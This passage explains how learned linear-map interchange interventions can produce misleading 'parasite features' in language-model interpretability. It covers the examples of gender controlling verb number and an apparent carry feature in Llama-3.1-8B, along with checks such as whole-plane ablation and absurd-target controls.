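Sutter and colleagues show that linear maps can mislead too. They begin with an imaginary English language model that matches verbs to singular and plural subjects, and add a neuron that records whether the subject is masculine or feminine but has no outgoing weights. An interchange along a direction halfway between this neuron and the direction for verb number could make the subject's gender control whether the verb is singular or plural, which never happens when the model runs without intervention.

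They call the result a *parasite feature*. It combines two directions that are causally unrelated in the network: a *discriminative direction*, which separates the inputs by some property, and a *steering direction*, which changes the output. Unlike Makelov and colleagues' dormant direction, the steering direction may be active on ordinary inputs, and the network may use the discriminative direction for some other task. The changed activations can therefore look more natural than those in the dormant case.

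A linear map is more flexible than a rotation because it can read one direction and write another. The interchange becomes

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + \big[r \cdot (h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})\big]\, w .$$

In a rotation, $r$ and $w$ are the same unit vector. Sutter and colleagues' construction sets $r$ to the discriminative direction $d$ and, if the steering direction $s$ is perpendicular to $d$, sets $w = d + \lambda s$. The intervention then produces a shift along $s$ equal to $\lambda$ times the difference between base and source along $d$.

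Their theorem gives conditions under which some $\lambda$ works for every pair of inputs:

- The discriminative direction separates the two classes with a gap between them.
- Moving far enough either way along the steering direction reliably sets the output.
- The two directions aren't parallel.
- The classes are compact enough, relative to the gap between them, that one value of $\lambda$ moves inputs past the steering threshold when the classes differ and leaves them on the same side when the classes match.

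For example, suppose one class lies between 4 and 5 along $d$ and the other between −5 and −4. Along $s$, all inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the output changes reliably beyond ±2. With $\lambda = 0.5$, an interchange between classes shifts the activation by at least 4 along $s$, enough to move it from −1 past 2. An interchange within a class shifts it by at most 0.5, so it stays between −2 and 2. This can happen even if the network does not connect $d$ with $s$.

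Sutter and colleagues prove a similar theorem for rotations, but its conditions are stricter, and the example above doesn't meet them. A rotation can't amplify the difference between classes, and their construction transfers only half of that difference to the steering direction. Both proofs also assume that the network gives the algorithm's answer when nobody intervenes. This is true of a model that adds correctly, but not of one that is supposed to choose verbs by gender.

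#### Gender and verb number

The first experiment tested this kind of false rule in the language model Pythia-1b. The researchers trained interchanges to make a masculine subject lead to a singular verb and a feminine subject to a plural one. All the subjects were singular, so correct English always needed a singular verb. They used 400 training pairs and 50 new pairs, and intervened in the residual stream at the last token of the subject.

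The main maps were slightly more expressive than rotations. Each map rotated the whole space and then applied a linear transformation to only two of the new coordinates, and the interchange swapped one of those two. These maps made gender control verb number in many layers, while plain rotations did so less consistently.

Results varied in other models. In Qwen2-1.5b, the best interchange with the more flexible map multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 17, compared with 8 for a rotation. In GPT2-Medium, the rotation did at least as well as the flexible map, multiplying the odds by about 13 compared with 12. Sutter and colleagues leave open whether the rotation had found a parasite feature in GPT2-Medium. All these interventions were in the residual stream, so following Makelov and colleagues' advice to work there doesn't rule out misleading results.

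#### Carrying the one

The second task is more worrying because its algorithm is plausible, whereas nobody would seriously propose that gender controls verb number. To add 27 and 64, a model might add the ones digits, record whether their sum exceeds 9, and use this record to compute the tens digit. If it does, replacing the record with the one from 18 + 11, which needs no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81.

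Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, solves over 99% of such problems. No rotation found in an earlier benchmark isolated the carry, but Sutter and colleagues' more flexible map made the interchange work, most effectively at layer 20. The usual conclusion would be that they had found the carry.

To test this reading, they moved activations to points across the map's plane and recorded how the output changed. Problems with and without a carry lay far apart along one diagonal, but both groups were in a region where the output didn't change. Moving along the other diagonal raised or lowered the answer by 10. The gender map had the same layout. For comparison, they fitted a map to real subject-verb number agreement. In that map, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.

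They then removed the whole plane from layer 20. Accuracy was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for the unmodified model and an average of 99.12% after removing random planes. The difference from the random planes is more than twice the reported spread of 0.13 points, so the plane may have some effect. But close to half of all pairs of ones digits require a carry, so losing the carry altogether should have lowered accuracy far more. Sutter and colleagues caution that later layers can compensate for an ablation, so the small drop is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model doesn't use the plane.

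In the most revealing test, the property stayed the same, but the map was trained to change the answer by an amount other than 10. The interchange succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for every amount from 1 to 9, even though no sensible addition algorithm adds, for example, 7 to the answer when the ones digits produce a carry. Success with 10 is therefore poor evidence for a carry mechanism, because the method succeeds almost regardless of the target.

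Another experiment made the topic of a review control its sentiment. The researchers intervened on sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding" and trained the map to associate entertainment with "positive" and food with "negative". On new sentences, an interchange between topics made the target label 37 times as likely relative to the other label.

Despite these results, Llama might have a carry feature that it stores nonlinearly, as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge. Their definition also leaves some cases unclear, because they don't formally define when two directions are causally unrelated and offer only conditions that they believe are sufficient. Gender and verb number are clearly separate in English, but a carry and a change of 10 are related in arithmetic, so the diagnosis in the arithmetic case depends on the plane, the ablation and the absurd targets.

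### Checking a successful intervention

The three-unit network is a convenient way to test the checks. The table compares the misleading direction with unit 3, which carries the signal, using −1 as the base input and 1 as the source input.

| Check | Direction across units 1 and 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Interchange | Output becomes 1 | Output becomes 1 |
| Output across the units involved | Both classes lie where unit 2 is 0 and the output doesn't change | The classes lie at −1 and 1, which give different outputs |
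| Interchange on each unit alone | No effect | Output becomes 1 |
| Distance to the nearest natural activation | 1.41 | 2 |
| Same distance, counting only units that the output reads | 1 | 0 |
| Ablating the direction | Output becomes 0 | Output becomes 0 |
| Ablating every unit involved | Output unchanged | Output becomes 0 |

Two of these checks can mislead. The interchange on unit 3 moves further from natural activations than the misleading interchange does when distance is measured over all units, because it leaves unit 1 at −1 while setting unit 3 to 1. This departure is harmless because the output does not depend on unit 1. Researchers should therefore measure distance in the part of the space that later layers use, when that part is known.

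Ablating the misleading direction alone changes $(y, 0, y)$ to $(y/2, -y/2, y)$. This activates unit 2 and makes the output 0, so the ablation seems to confirm that the network uses the direction. Sutter and colleagues were right to remove the whole plane, because ablating units 1 and 2 together leaves $(0, 0, y)$ and the correct output.

In a real network, the researcher has to choose which plane to plot. One option is the plane given by a two-dimensional map like Sutter and colleagues'. For a single direction in an MLP, another is the plane spanned by its null-space part and the remainder, which can also be swapped separately. The plot should cover many base inputs and mark where ordinary inputs of each class fall. Their positions relative to the output regions are more informative than the angle between the two directions, because a linear map can change angles. If both classes fall in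 the same region, their difference within the plane doesn't explain why the network gives them different answers.

The absurd target works like a control task for a probe. The researcher keeps the same layer, map, number of training pairs and test procedure, and changes only the output the interchange should produce. If the map succeeds equally well with a rule that there is no reason to expect the network to follow, the researcher should restrict the map or look for other evidence. Replacing the layer's weights with random ones, as Makelov and colleagues did, is a similar control for the network. These controls show how easily the method could succeed even if the network did not use the direction, but they cannot show that a particular direction is misleading.
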